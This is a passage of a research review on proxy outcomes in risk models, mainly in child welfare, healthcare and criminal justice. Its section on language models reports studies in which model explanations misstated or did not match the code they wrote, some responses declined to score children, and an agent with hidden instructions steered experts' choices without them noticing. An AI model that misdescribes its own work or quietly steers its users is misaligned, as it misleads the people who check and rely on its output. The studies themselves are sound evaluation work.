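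Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table does not reliably describe most of them. The harmful case still seems realistic. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, and in simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, using a harmful model could raise its AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

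Models that have drifted are often retrained on recent data. At the cancer center, this would make things worse. The new model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, which is now accurate, and the case for leaving them untreated would look stronger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical example about a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs. A hospital stops offering it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, a group that includes stem-cell transplant patients. Without it, fewer of them survive. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses the machine on these patients.

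Acting on a forecast can hide whether it was right, even if the action harms no one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast was right and the decision did the patient little harm. But the record looks the same as that of a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn and whom treatment would have saved.

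## Language models that choose what to predict

Training a risk model only on untreated people takes one extra line of code, but whoever writes the code has to know to include it. Analysts increasingly ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to write such code. Some systems let doctors request a risk model in ordinary language. If the request doesn't specify what to predict and which records to learn from, the code the language model writes determines both.

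Zhang and Coston tested how well this works with 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. They asked for risk models in three settings where past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes:

| Setting | Past decision | Recorded outcome | What the code should estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Investigating a report | New report within six months | Chance of a new report if nobody investigates |
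| Healthcare | Enrolling a patient in care management | Medical spending | Spending without the program |
| Employment | Enrolling someone in job training | Later earnings | Earnings without the training |

The researchers wrote seven versions of each request and sent every version to each model 30 times, because the same request can get different answers. This produced 9,240 responses, including those for a second set of child welfare data. They had Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the 11 models, score the code and the explanation separately, and they didn't run the code. Code passed if it used a suitable method, such as training only on untreated people or weighting them correctly.

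The scoring took for granted that there was no confounding, so code that passed could still give a real county wrong estimates.

### One request and one answer

The shortest child welfare request described each column of the data, showed ten synthetic records and asked for a model of re-referral to "inform future screening decisions". According to the column descriptions, families whose calls were screened in had been referred to services such as counseling and home visits. An attentive analyst could have inferred that these services might have prevented some new reports, but the request did not state this.

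In one response, GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newer models, supplied code and correctly explained that screening affects outcomes and that the predictions described risk under the county's past screening practices, not risk without services. A county that ran the code would still get predictions of the wrong kind of risk. Across 30 responses to this request, the model explained the problem in 28 but never corrected it.

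### How much the request matters

Without guidance, the six earlier models produced no correct code for child welfare or healthcare, and were right in 20 percent of responses for employment. The five newer models were right in 23 percent of responses for child welfare, 2 percent for healthcare and 78 percent for employment. Fuller requests helped a great deal, as the child welfare results show:

| What the request added | Correct code, earlier models | Correct code, newer models |
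|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| How screening may affect outcomes, and when the county will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| The same, plus a brief mention that "high risk" means risk if screened out | 56% | 99% |
| The same, with that risk defined as re-referral | 68% | 100% |
| The target in mathematical notation, and the assumption of no confounding | 93% | 100% |
| An instruction to train only on screened-out calls, with the reason | 99% | 100% |
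| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99% | 100% |

Accuracy varied widely among the models behind each average. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 24 of the newer models' 34 correct responses without guidance, while Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 7 of its 30. The 51 percent in the second row combines GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which were right in 89 of 90 responses, with three other earlier models that were right in 2 of 90. Those three included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano, so the table probably exaggerates how much language models improved between the two sets.

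The request in the second row also gives away much of the answer by stating that screening may have protective effects, and that the code can learn from past screening decisions but the finished model must not need them as an input. The newer models' near-perfect results show that they can act on a strong hint, but an analyst who has never thought about past decisions is unlikely to provide one.

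Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the data come from a job-training experiment that is famous in research on causal inference. But familiarity with the literature on a data set doesn't seem to be enough for good results. About a quarter of the newer models' healthcare responses named the 2019 study behind the patient data, its authors or related work, yet healthcare had the worst results. That study is famous for showing that cost is a poor measure of need, which is a different problem from estimating the effect of enrolling patients.

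The healthcare failures may also matter less in practice. Fewer than 1 percent of the patients were enrolled in the program, so leaving them out would barely change most predictions. It could matter more for the sickest patients, whom hospitals are most likely to enroll. In the child welfare data, by contrast, the county had investigated about half of the calls.

### Explanations that do not match the code

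In 57 percent of the newer models' unguided child welfare responses, the explanation described the problem with past decisions but the code did nothing about it. The figure was 40 percent for healthcare and 14 percent for employment. The 150 child welfare responses divide as follows:

| What the explanation did | Code correct | Code wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Described the problem | 34 | 23 |
| Described it and said that the code did not solve it | 0 | 63 |
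| Did not describe it | 0 | 30 |

A reviewer who read only the explanations and approved every analysis that describes the problem would approve 120 analyses, 86 of which have the wrong code. A more careful reader would catch the 63 with an explicit warning, but someone would have to look at the code to catch the other 23. Clear warnings were less common in healthcare, where only 25 of the 60 mismatched responses had one.

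These numbers are somewhat less certain than those for the code alone. One of the researchers checked a sample of 105 responses from newer models and agreed with the judge about the code in 104 cases and about whether the explanation described the problem in 95.

The request asked for a model of recorded re-referrals, so it is reasonable for a response to supply one and warn the reader about what it leaves out. But the warning is in the explanation, and the county installs only the code, so a screener who later sees a score of 17 has no way of knowing about the warning.

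Sometimes the explanation was false. In one response, the language model wrote code that trained a predictive model on both screened-in and screened-out calls, then told the user that the predictive model ranked children by their risk if the county did not screen them in. Among the earlier language models, such misleading claims were more common when the request described the setting (8.1 percent) than when it gave no guidance (3.8 percent). These models may have repeated the user's description of the target without implementing it. The newer language models made misleading claims in 7 of 1,800 responses to the same kinds of request.

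Correct code can also come with an explanation that leaves out something important. When the request told the newer models to train only on untreated people, they always did, but only 21 percent of their responses named any assumption that this method needs, compared with 2 percent for the earlier models. An analyst who had copied the instruction would not learn from the other responses when the method fails.

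Asking the language model to check itself helps only partly. In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked the six earlier models to rate, as a percentage, their confidence that their choice of training records avoided the distortion from past services. The models could answer "N/A" if their code made no attempt to avoid it. They answered "N/A" for 306 of 410 responses with wrong code, but also for 104 of 830 with correct code. In 331 cases, the model answered "N/A" to this question but gave a level of confidence in the same code when offered categories such as "somewhat confident".

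### Responses that declined to score children

In 44 child welfare responses, the language model declined to build a model that scored individual children. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 43 of these, including 21 of its 60 responses to the request without guidance. These responses cited concerns about ranking children and families and offered analyses of whole groups instead, such as re-referral rates for screened-in and screened-out calls. Zhang and Coston left the refusals out of their success rates. They advise analysts to take such concerns seriously but not to rely on a language model to raise them. This seems wise, since none of the newer models declined.

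### Experts who adopt the agent's choice

A human expert could overrule a language model's choice of target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how often experts overrule an AI agent when either choice is defensible. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyze data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was a fellow there.

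The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory program. The cooperative's board wanted the program to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent but had not said how to measure productivity. Crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost were both defensible measures. The analysts also had to choose a statistical method, which farms to include and how much weight to give each farm.

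For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favor. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92 percent for the outcome measure, the decision most like choosing a prediction target. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

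The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.07). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis, which Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests that an agent can largely determine a conclusion by influencing how people measure things.

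When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. A county that asked its analyst why the model predicts placement instead of re-referral might therefore hear a good argument without learning that it came from the software.

Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. Many analysts probably had no opinion to give up, since they were new to farming and the agent usually stated its preference first. A county analyst who knows child protection well might resist more. The trial also used a single invented task, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

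The hidden instructions made the agent's choices more one-sided than usual, but even without them it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many counties asked the same language model for a risk model, they could all end up with the same proxy, and their agreement would look like independent support for it.

The agent may still have made the work better overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. But 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the comparison group was just 11 people who had chosen to work without the agent. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

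*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a less favorable result from a study in which twenty professionals worked on the same data science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often left parts unfinished to break the task down and check the agent's work.

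Checking for errors would not have revealed the coin flips, however, because neither option was an error. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows that agents with opposing beliefs about immigration, analyzing the same data, tended to pick methods that supported their beliefs, even though every analysis the researchers kept had passed a methodological review. How the agents measured immigration affected the results most.

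### How to ask for a risk model and check the answer

Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state two versions of the target. The *theoretical estimand* is the quantity they want to know, whether or not anyone can observe it, and the *empirical estimand* is what they will calculate from the records. For a child abuse hotline, the theoretical estimand could be a child's risk of harm if the county screens out the report, and the empirical estimand could be the rate of re-referral among screened-out children with the same records.

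Writing down both has a useful side effect. To get from the first to the second, the analyst has to assume that a new phone call is a reasonable stand-in for harm, and may have second thoughts on seeing that in writing. The request to the language model should then say:

- which column holds the outcome, and when the agency measured it
- which column holds the past decision, and how that decision could have changed the outcome
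- which predictors were available before the decision
- which records to train on, and what has to be true for those records to give the right answer

When the response arrives, the reviewer should set the explanation aside and find the same items in the code: the columns it uses, the records it trains on, any weights, and how it produces a prediction for a new case. The reviewer should then compare the code with the explanation. This check is needed even when accuracy is high. The reviewer should also ask whether a change in policy or data collection has made the assumptions implausible.

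Nobody has tested whether these guidelines improve real projects. The guidelines also give little protection against an agent that argues for a target before the analyst has chosen one. KIberblick suggests that analysts write down their preference before asking, then request the best argument for the other side. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes a standing instruction for the agent to list such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

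An analyst can follow all of this advice and still predict the wrong outcome. In the healthcare test, code with a perfect score estimates what patients would cost without the program, but the hospital wants to know how ill they are.

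## Tests of whether a proxy matches the goal

Held-out cases include only the proxy, so testing on them can't show whether a model predicts the goal. Guerdan and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of indirect evidence instead, each of which can expose some mismatches and miss others.

### Imagining a perfect prediction

The easiest check requires no data. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) call it the *Oracle Test* in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. The tester imagines an oracle that always knows whether the predicted event will happen to each person, then lists the concerns that remain. The team, which included both lead developers of the Allegheny tool, ran the test on the tool's target, placement in foster care.

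Suppose the oracle tells a screening team that if the county investigates the report about the boy with the bruised arm, it will remove him within two years. The team would still not know:

- whether he is in danger. Removal stands in for severe maltreatment, and it may do so better for some racial groups than for others if people report and investigate them at different rates.
- why the county will remove him.
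- whether help for the family could prevent the removal.
- how much weight to give the removal compared with everything else that matters, such as the distress an investigation causes.

The team would learn even less from an answer of "no removal", because the oracle gives that answer both for a child who is safe and for a child whose danger no investigator will ever discover.

The test separates complaints about accuracy from complaints about the target. In the same paper, the developers raised the AUC for placement from 0.74 to 0.80 by switching to a more flexible model. This helps with the complaint that the model ranks placements badly, but all the problems listed above would remain even at an AUC of 1.

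The Oracle Test doesn't measure how serious each concern is, and people can list only the concerns they think of. Chouldechova and colleagues listed a possible bias in their target but still described placement as "a good proxy for severe child maltreatment". They may have been right, but a thought experiment like the Oracle Test can't show whether they were.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose that developers first write down what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. For a child abuse hotline, their example is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The developers then compare this ideal outcome with the outcomes they have data on, and note for whom the two are likely to differ. For example, at the same level of risk,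 re-referral is more likely for poor families and families of color.

I think this order is better, because developers who start from the available columns may never write the goal down. But the protocol is only a sketch. The researchers made up the sample answers and left testing the questions on practitioners to later work.

### Checking a score against several outcomes

If the records contain several outcomes related to the goal, developers can train a model on one and test it on the others, which Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*. A county could train a model on removal, score held-out children, and calculate how well the scores rank them by findings of abuse, new reports and injuries treated in hospital. It would then repeat this with each of the other outcomes as the target. A target whose model predicts all the outcomes well is a better candidate than one whose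 model predicts only the outcome it was trained on. The hospital experiment used this method with models trained on costs and on chronic conditions.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose target variables, found that some already compare several outcomes. It also describes simpler checks. Some participants tried to "poke holes" in a label by looking for cases that it put in the wrong category. One, who had built a model to predict which medical records were clinically relevant, ran a field study to see whether it saved clinicians time. A county that uses removal from the home as its label could poke holes in it by reading the files of a few children removed for reasons unrelated to safety, and a few who were hurt at home and never removed. The county would learn that the label can be wrong, but not how often.

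Social scientists have names for what such comparisons can show, because they have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply the idea to algorithms and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Of the seven aspects they distinguish, three involve comparing a measure with other data:

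- *Convergent validity* means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing whose validity is already established. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whom a model based on pupils' test scores rated poorly, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her.
- *Predictive validity* means that the measure predicts something else that is related to the goal and is not part of the measure. Taller people usually weigh more, so measurements of height should partly predict weight. The check of removal scores against hospital injuries tested predictive validity.
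- *Discriminant validity* means that the measure is related to other things only as much as the goal is. A measure of social and economic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. So would one that had no correlation with race in the United States, where status and race are in fact related.

A score can pass some of these checks and fail another. Suppose a county compares its 100 highest-scoring children with its 100 lowest-scoring ones:

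| What the county compares | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Kind of validity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker rated the child unsafe | 60 | 10 | Convergent | Pass |
| Hospital treated an injury in the next year | 9 | 3 | Predictive | Pass |
| Family was behind on its rent | 85 | 10 | Discriminant | Fail |

Even a good measure of danger could show some difference in the last row, because poor children may well be in somewhat more danger. But this score separates families by unpaid rent more sharply than by either sign of danger, so it may mostly measure poverty. If so, poverty could also explain the two passes.

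*proxymate* (2026), which presents a software package for checking proxies, warns that estimates based on a proxy can be systematically wrong even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal. In an invented trial, home visits cut injuries from 10 to 7 per 100 children, but removals from home, the proxy, rise from 5 to 6 because the visitors notice more problems. The two outcomes still correlate, since the children who are removed may be largely the ones who get hurt. But a county that judged the program by removals would conclude that it did harm.

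The package therefore checks a proxy at four levels: whether the data represent the right population, whether the proxy measures individual cases well, whether it leads to the right estimate or decision, and whether it still works in a new setting. In the invented trial, removal might measure individual cases well but lead to the wrong decision, which the county can discover only if someone also counts injuries.

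### When one agency produces all the evidence

Agreement between outcomes is weak evidence if they share a source. Suppose that in both the north and the south of a county, 20 of every 100 reported children are in danger. The agency investigates 80 percent of reports from the north and 20 percent from the south, and its investigators recognize danger whenever they see it:

| Per 100 reported children | North | South |
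|---|---|---|
| In danger | 20 | 20 |
| Agency finds abuse or neglect | 16 | 4 |
| Agency provides services | 12 | 3 |
| Agency removes the child | 8 | 2 |

Children in the north appear four times as likely to be in danger on all three of the agency's outcomes. A developer who trained a model on one outcome and tested it on the other two would find that the three agree, but only because they all depend on the same decision to investigate.

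Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can create "a false sense of security". COMPAS scores, for instance, would probably correlate with other scores trained on arrests, which would hide that none of them measures crime. Coston and colleagues repeat a similar warning from earlier research that the comparison measure may have the same limitations as the one being tested.

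Hospital records would be a better check in the invented county because a child can get to a hospital without an investigation. These records could still be misleading, for example if southern families mostly use a hospital across the county line.

*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) addresses the same problem in automated scores for text. A score can appear valid because it agrees with a second label, even when both come from the same passage. The proposed audit keeps the score fixed, derives the label again from a different part of the text, and measures how much agreement remains. Outsiders can rarely do this because published evaluations seldom include the necessary material. A county can more easily run a similar test by keeping its scores fixed and asking a school or hospital for a second outcome.

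### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

It is hard to say how much correlation with poverty or race is too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, avoids setting a cutoff by comparing outcomes with each other. The analyst names at least one *permissible* proxy, which reasonably reflects the goal, and an *impermissible* one, which the model should not be predicting. The model has discriminant validity if

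E[loss for the impermissible proxy] > E[loss for the permissible proxy]

for every permissible proxy. The loss is a penalty that grows the further a prediction is from what happened. Before calculating it, the analyst recalibrates the score for each outcome separately, which turns it into an estimated probability of that outcome. A statistical test then checks whether the difference in loss could be due to chance. If it could, the result is inconclusive, because either the model lacks discriminant validity or the sample is too small.

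Coston applied this test to a model that uses law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The model's predictions had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.50 for gender and 0.89 for whether a student was White. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. A version designed to hide race also failed.

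The AUCs are a good reason to worry about the model, but the formal test adds less evidence than it seems to. In these data, 93 percent of students were White. After recalibration, a score that contains no information about anyone would give every student a 93 percent chance of being White, which is nearly right for most of them, and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, which is never close. Its loss would therefore be much lower for race than for grades, so it too would appear to predict race best. Coston recalibrates to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but recalibration can't do that. A fairer comparison would measure how much the model's score improves on such a constant guess for each outcome.

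Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permissible proxy. The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS failed the test for both age and race, though only narrowly for race (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). As Coston points out, a pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, not that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

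### How much mislabeling would change the conclusion

A researcher who has no second outcome can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion. Liu and colleagues treat a conclusion as better supported if it holds under a range of plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the goal.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out the mathematics for re-arrest. They make two assumptions that they call implausible but convenient:

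- The police never arrest an innocent person. The only errors are then *hidden recidivists*, people who commit a new crime and avoid arrest.
- The records of Black defendants are free of errors. The analysis therefore varies only α, the share of White defendants who are hidden recidivists. The researchers show separately how to drop this assumption.

One of their results concerns the *false positive rate*, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score had labeled high-risk. Among White defendants, let H be the share who were not arrested again and had a high-risk label, and L the share who were not arrested again and had a low-risk label. Then

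(H − α) / (H + L − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ H / (H + L − α)

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 White defendants are not arrested again and that 15 of the 60 had a high-risk label. The recorded false positive rate is 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. If 10 of the 60 reoffended without being arrested, only 50 did not reoffend. The actual false positive rate could then be anywhere from 10 percent (5 out of 50), if all 10 had a high-risk label, to 30 percent (15 out of 50), if all 10 had a low-risk label.

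The AUC of COMPAS for White defendants is about as uncertain:

| White defendants who are hidden recidivists | Possible AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 12% | 0.51 to 0.84 |

If 12 percent of White defendants reoffended without being arrested again, White defendants would reoffend as often as Black defendants are re-arrested. One popular defense of COMPAS was that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal re-arrest rates. If so, the gap in error rates should shrink when the true rates of reoffending are equal. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of distributing these hidden recidivists, the gap would be larger than the recorded one.

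Conclusions about calibration were even easier to overturn. COMPAS seemed well calibrated by race, but 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to change that if all had a score of 8 out of 10, or 30 if there were a limit on how many could share a score. In data from Pennsylvania, a score that the researchers built seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That finding would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders were hidden recidivists, which would be 6.9 percent of all the White offenders who committed new crimes. Errors in arrest records could therefore hide a score's bias or make a fair score look biased.

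These cases are extreme, and hidden recidivists probably don't all have the same score. But the data can't rule that out, and so few assaults lead to an arrest that a hidden share of 5 or 12 percent is plausible. The second assumption seems more doubtful. It fits drug offenses, but the police seem more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault, so the hidden recidivists for those crimes may be disproportionately Black.

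A sensitivity analysis covers only the errors its analysts include. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) extended the method to three problems at once: a flawed proxy, selective data, and decisions that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank sets on a loan. They found a flawed proxy in 69 percent of the standard fairness data sets they examined, and at least one of the three problems in all of them. With errors of a realistic size, the range of possible answers was often too wide for a fairness test to be informative.

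Demographic parity, where a model flags the same share of each group, was the least fragile measure. It doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, so errors in them can't affect it. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model flags the right people.

### Simulations in which the goal is known

Researchers can also simulate a population and assign each person a value for both the goal and the proxy. They then apply a method to the proxy and check the result against the goal, as in the test of counterfactual risk models on 100,000 simulated people. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) used a simulation to study how a language model's labeling errors affect hospitals' tests of a diagnostic model. When 10 percent of patients had the disease, these errors distorted measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the diagnostic model flags) far more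 than measured specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

A calculation for 1,000 patients shows how large the distortion can be. The diagnostic model flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The labels are right for every sick patient but wrongly mark 90 healthy ones as sick, so there are 190 patients with a "sick" label:

| | "Sick" patients whom the model flags | Measured sensitivity |
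|---|---|---|
| True labels | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Labels with unrelated errors | 99 of 190 | 52% |
| Labels wrong about the same 90 healthy patients as the model | 180 of 190 | 95% |

The last two rows have the same number of labeling errors, but the model looks terrible in one and excellent in the other. The result depends on whether the model and the labels are wrong about the same patients, and the person who writes the simulation decides that.

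Simulations can make a method look better than it is because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, researchers often design the simulated data to highlight the problem their method solves. For example, a method might correct for unrecorded illness by assuming that 30 percent of cases go unrecorded everywhere. It would work well in a simulation that hides 30 percent of cases at random. But if a city and a rural district each have 100 sick people, and doctors record 90 cases in the city and 50 in the district, dividing by 0.7 gives estimates of about 129 and 71. The total is correct, but allocating help by these estimates would still send far too much to the city.

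A simulation is more convincing if the researchers also test conditions that violate their assumptions and report when the method fails. Even then, it shows only how the method would behave under the simulated conditions, not whether those conditions hold in a real county.

### What experiments on human decisions leave out

Experiments could show whether people notice a mismatch between proxy and goal, but few have tried. Guerdan and colleagues extended an earlier review of experiments on decisions made with a model's help to include studies from 2022. Of the 72 experiments they examined, just six looked at any part of the problem:

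| What the experiment examined | Task | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the model lacks | Predicting house prices | 2 |
| Measurement error | Judging whether online comments are toxic | 1 |
| Selection bias | Hiring | 1 |
| Omitted payoffs | Judicial decisions | 2 |

Only one experiment dealt directly with a proxy that measures the goal badly. None of the experiments varied whether past decisions had affected the outcomes, and none combined several sources of mismatch, although real deployments usually have several.

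In one typical experiment, people guessed the number of jellybeans in a picture, and the researchers tested whether showing the model's advice after a delay helped. A guess can't change the number of jellybeans, so the result may not apply to a screener whose decision affects whether a child enters foster care.

Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment on how to tell justified skepticism about a badly chosen target from a general dislike of algorithms. When a screener overrides a removal score, a manager may attribute it to either one. Without such research, the agency may push staff to follow a score they were right to doubt.

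## Ways to narrow the gap

The simplest remedy for a bad proxy is to replace it with a better one, as the hospital study did when it switched from medical cost to recorded illness. To help developers choose, a method proposed in 2025 compares candidate labels on about 1,000 records. Under guidelines proposed in 2026, analysts would write down the quantity they want before they pick a column. If an agency has no column much better than the one it already uses, it can try to build a better label, correct the predictions, change how its staff use them, or stop predicting.

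### Learning from experts when they agree

Child protection agencies have years of records of their screeners' decisions. A screener who sends an investigator to a family is usually responding to signs of danger, whether or not the child is later removed. But many decisions are wrong, and a model trained on all of them would repeat the mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning only from the decisions on which experts seem to agree.

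Usually only one screener decides each report, so nobody can observe agreement directly. The method infers it:

1. Train a model to predict the screeners' decisions from the records, and pick out the reports for which it is at least 95 percent sure of the decision.
2. Check that this certainty doesn't come from one or two people. *Influence functions* estimate how much a prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the reports for which a few screeners have most of the influence, or for which screeners pull the prediction in opposite directions.
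3. Train the final model on the screeners' decision for the reports that remain, and on the recorded outcome for all the others.

Suppose a county's files contain 200 reports about toddlers with a parent who recently left drug treatment. Screeners investigated 194 of them, but the county removed only 20 of those children, because most of the families accepted help. A model trained on removals gives such children a risk of about 10 percent. If many screeners made the decisions to investigate, the new method labels all 194 as cases to flag. If one night-shift worker made nearly all of those decisions, step 2 drops them because they may reflect only that worker's habits.

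The method assumes that, where experts agree, their decisions match the goal at least as often as the proxy does:

P(D = Y\* | experts agree) ≥ P(Y = Y\* | experts agree)

If this holds, the combined label is at least as accurate overall, because it matches the old one everywhere else. Suppose 150 of the 194 toddlers were in danger, including all 20 whom the county removed. The screeners' decisions are then correct for 150 children, while the removal label is correct for only 64, the 20 who were removed and the 44 who were safe and stayed at home. But if only 50 were in danger, again including those 20, the screeners are correct for 50 children and the removal label for 164. The screeners agree equally well in both cases, so their agreement can't show which case applies to the county.

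De-Arteaga and her colleagues tested the method on 46,544 reports that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it had a screening tool. The proxy was removal within two years. They kept two other outcomes out of the training data: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation, and whether the county offered the family services. They then examined the screened-in reports that each model ranked highest, mainly the top quarter.

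The model trained on removals failed to prioritize many families whose allegations were substantiated or who were offered help. A model trained only on screeners' decisions found far more of these families but was much worse at finding the children who were later removed. The model trained on the combined label was considerably better than the removal model at finding families with substantiated allegations or offers of help, and it still predicted removals significantly better than the model trained only on screeners' decisions.

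So the screeners were responding to something in the records that removal does not measure. It is less clear whether that was danger, because investigators from the same agency decided which allegations to substantiate and which families to help, and they may share the screeners' beliefs. The test also covers only reports that the county screened in, because nobody recorded these outcomes for the rest.

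The obvious objection is that experts can agree because they share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this with emergency room records. They decided that a patient needed priority if the patient would be hospitalized, was over 65 or reported severe pain, and used hospitalization alone as the proxy. The table shows how well each model ranked patients by their actual need for priority:

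| Simulated staff | AUC, trained on the proxy | AUC, trained on staff decisions | AUC, combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about most patients, guess about the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80 percent of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

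The method filters out a prejudice that only some experts hold, or that only sometimes decides a case, because such a prejudice doesn't make the experts' decisions predictable enough to pass step 1. But if all the experts act on the same prejudice every time, the final model learns it, and the county would have done better with the proxy alone.

The researchers suggest looking for warning signs by comparing how often the old and new models flag each group. In the simulation where every worker turned away every woman, the share of women flagged fell by 59 percentage points relative to men. But it also fell by 10 and 19 points in the two milder cases, where the combined label didn't reduce overall accuracy. A county that saw a 19-point shift would find it hard to tell whether it signaled a problem. On the real reports, 49 percent of those that the removal model ranked in the top quarter involved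 a Black child, compared with 50 percent for the combined label. This is mildly reassuring, but if removals and screening decisions share a racial bias, switching labels won't change the figures much.

The method has an advantage for reports that screeners always screen out. These reports leave no removal outcomes to reweight, but the method can use the screeners' consistent decisions as labels, though nobody could tell from the data if those decisions were wrong. The method also can't learn from what callers say on the phone, because it uses only decisions that the records can predict. De-Arteaga and her colleagues don't treat their results as a recommendation to use it in child protection.

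### Combining several outcomes

If removal and hospital injuries each capture part of the danger to a child, a developer can predict both and combine the scores:

combined score = w₁ × removal score + w₂ × injury score

A developer can train a separate model for each recorded outcome, put the models' scores on a common scale, and take a weighted average. Alternatively, the developer can combine the outcomes first and train one model on the result. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two approaches give the same answer with ordinary linear regression.

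Agencies already do this. Allegheny County has a tool for deciding which homeless people should get housing first. It adds up the predicted chances of three events within a year: a stay in a mental health hospital, a booking into jail, and four or more emergency room visits. Simply adding them is a choice about importance, because it counts a percentage point of jail risk the same as a percentage point of hospital risk.

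The weights can affect who gets help. Suppose one child is at the 95th percentile for removal and the 60th for injury, and another is at the 70th for removal and the 90th for injury. With equal weights, the second child ranks higher (80 versus 77.5). If removal counts for 70 percent, the first child ranks higher (84.5 versus 76).

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the public, synthetic version of the 2019 hospital data to measure how often the choice of target changes which patients are selected. They predicted total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic illness, and tried every possible weighting of the three. Nearly 5 percent of patients could move into or out of the selected group depending on the weights. When the researchers kept a single target and allowed slightly less accurate models of it, the figure was about 1 to 2 percent. The comparison is rough, because the formulas they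 cite for the two figures have different denominators. Still, it suggests that the choice of target may matter more than the choice between similar models of one target.

As in the original experiment, the choice of target changed the share of Black patients in the top 3 percent by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers then searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 5 percent on total cost, zero on avoidable cost and 95 percent on illness. This is close to predicting illness alone, so combining targets added little in this case to the older advice to predict illness, though the researchers describe the result as possibly the "best of both worlds".

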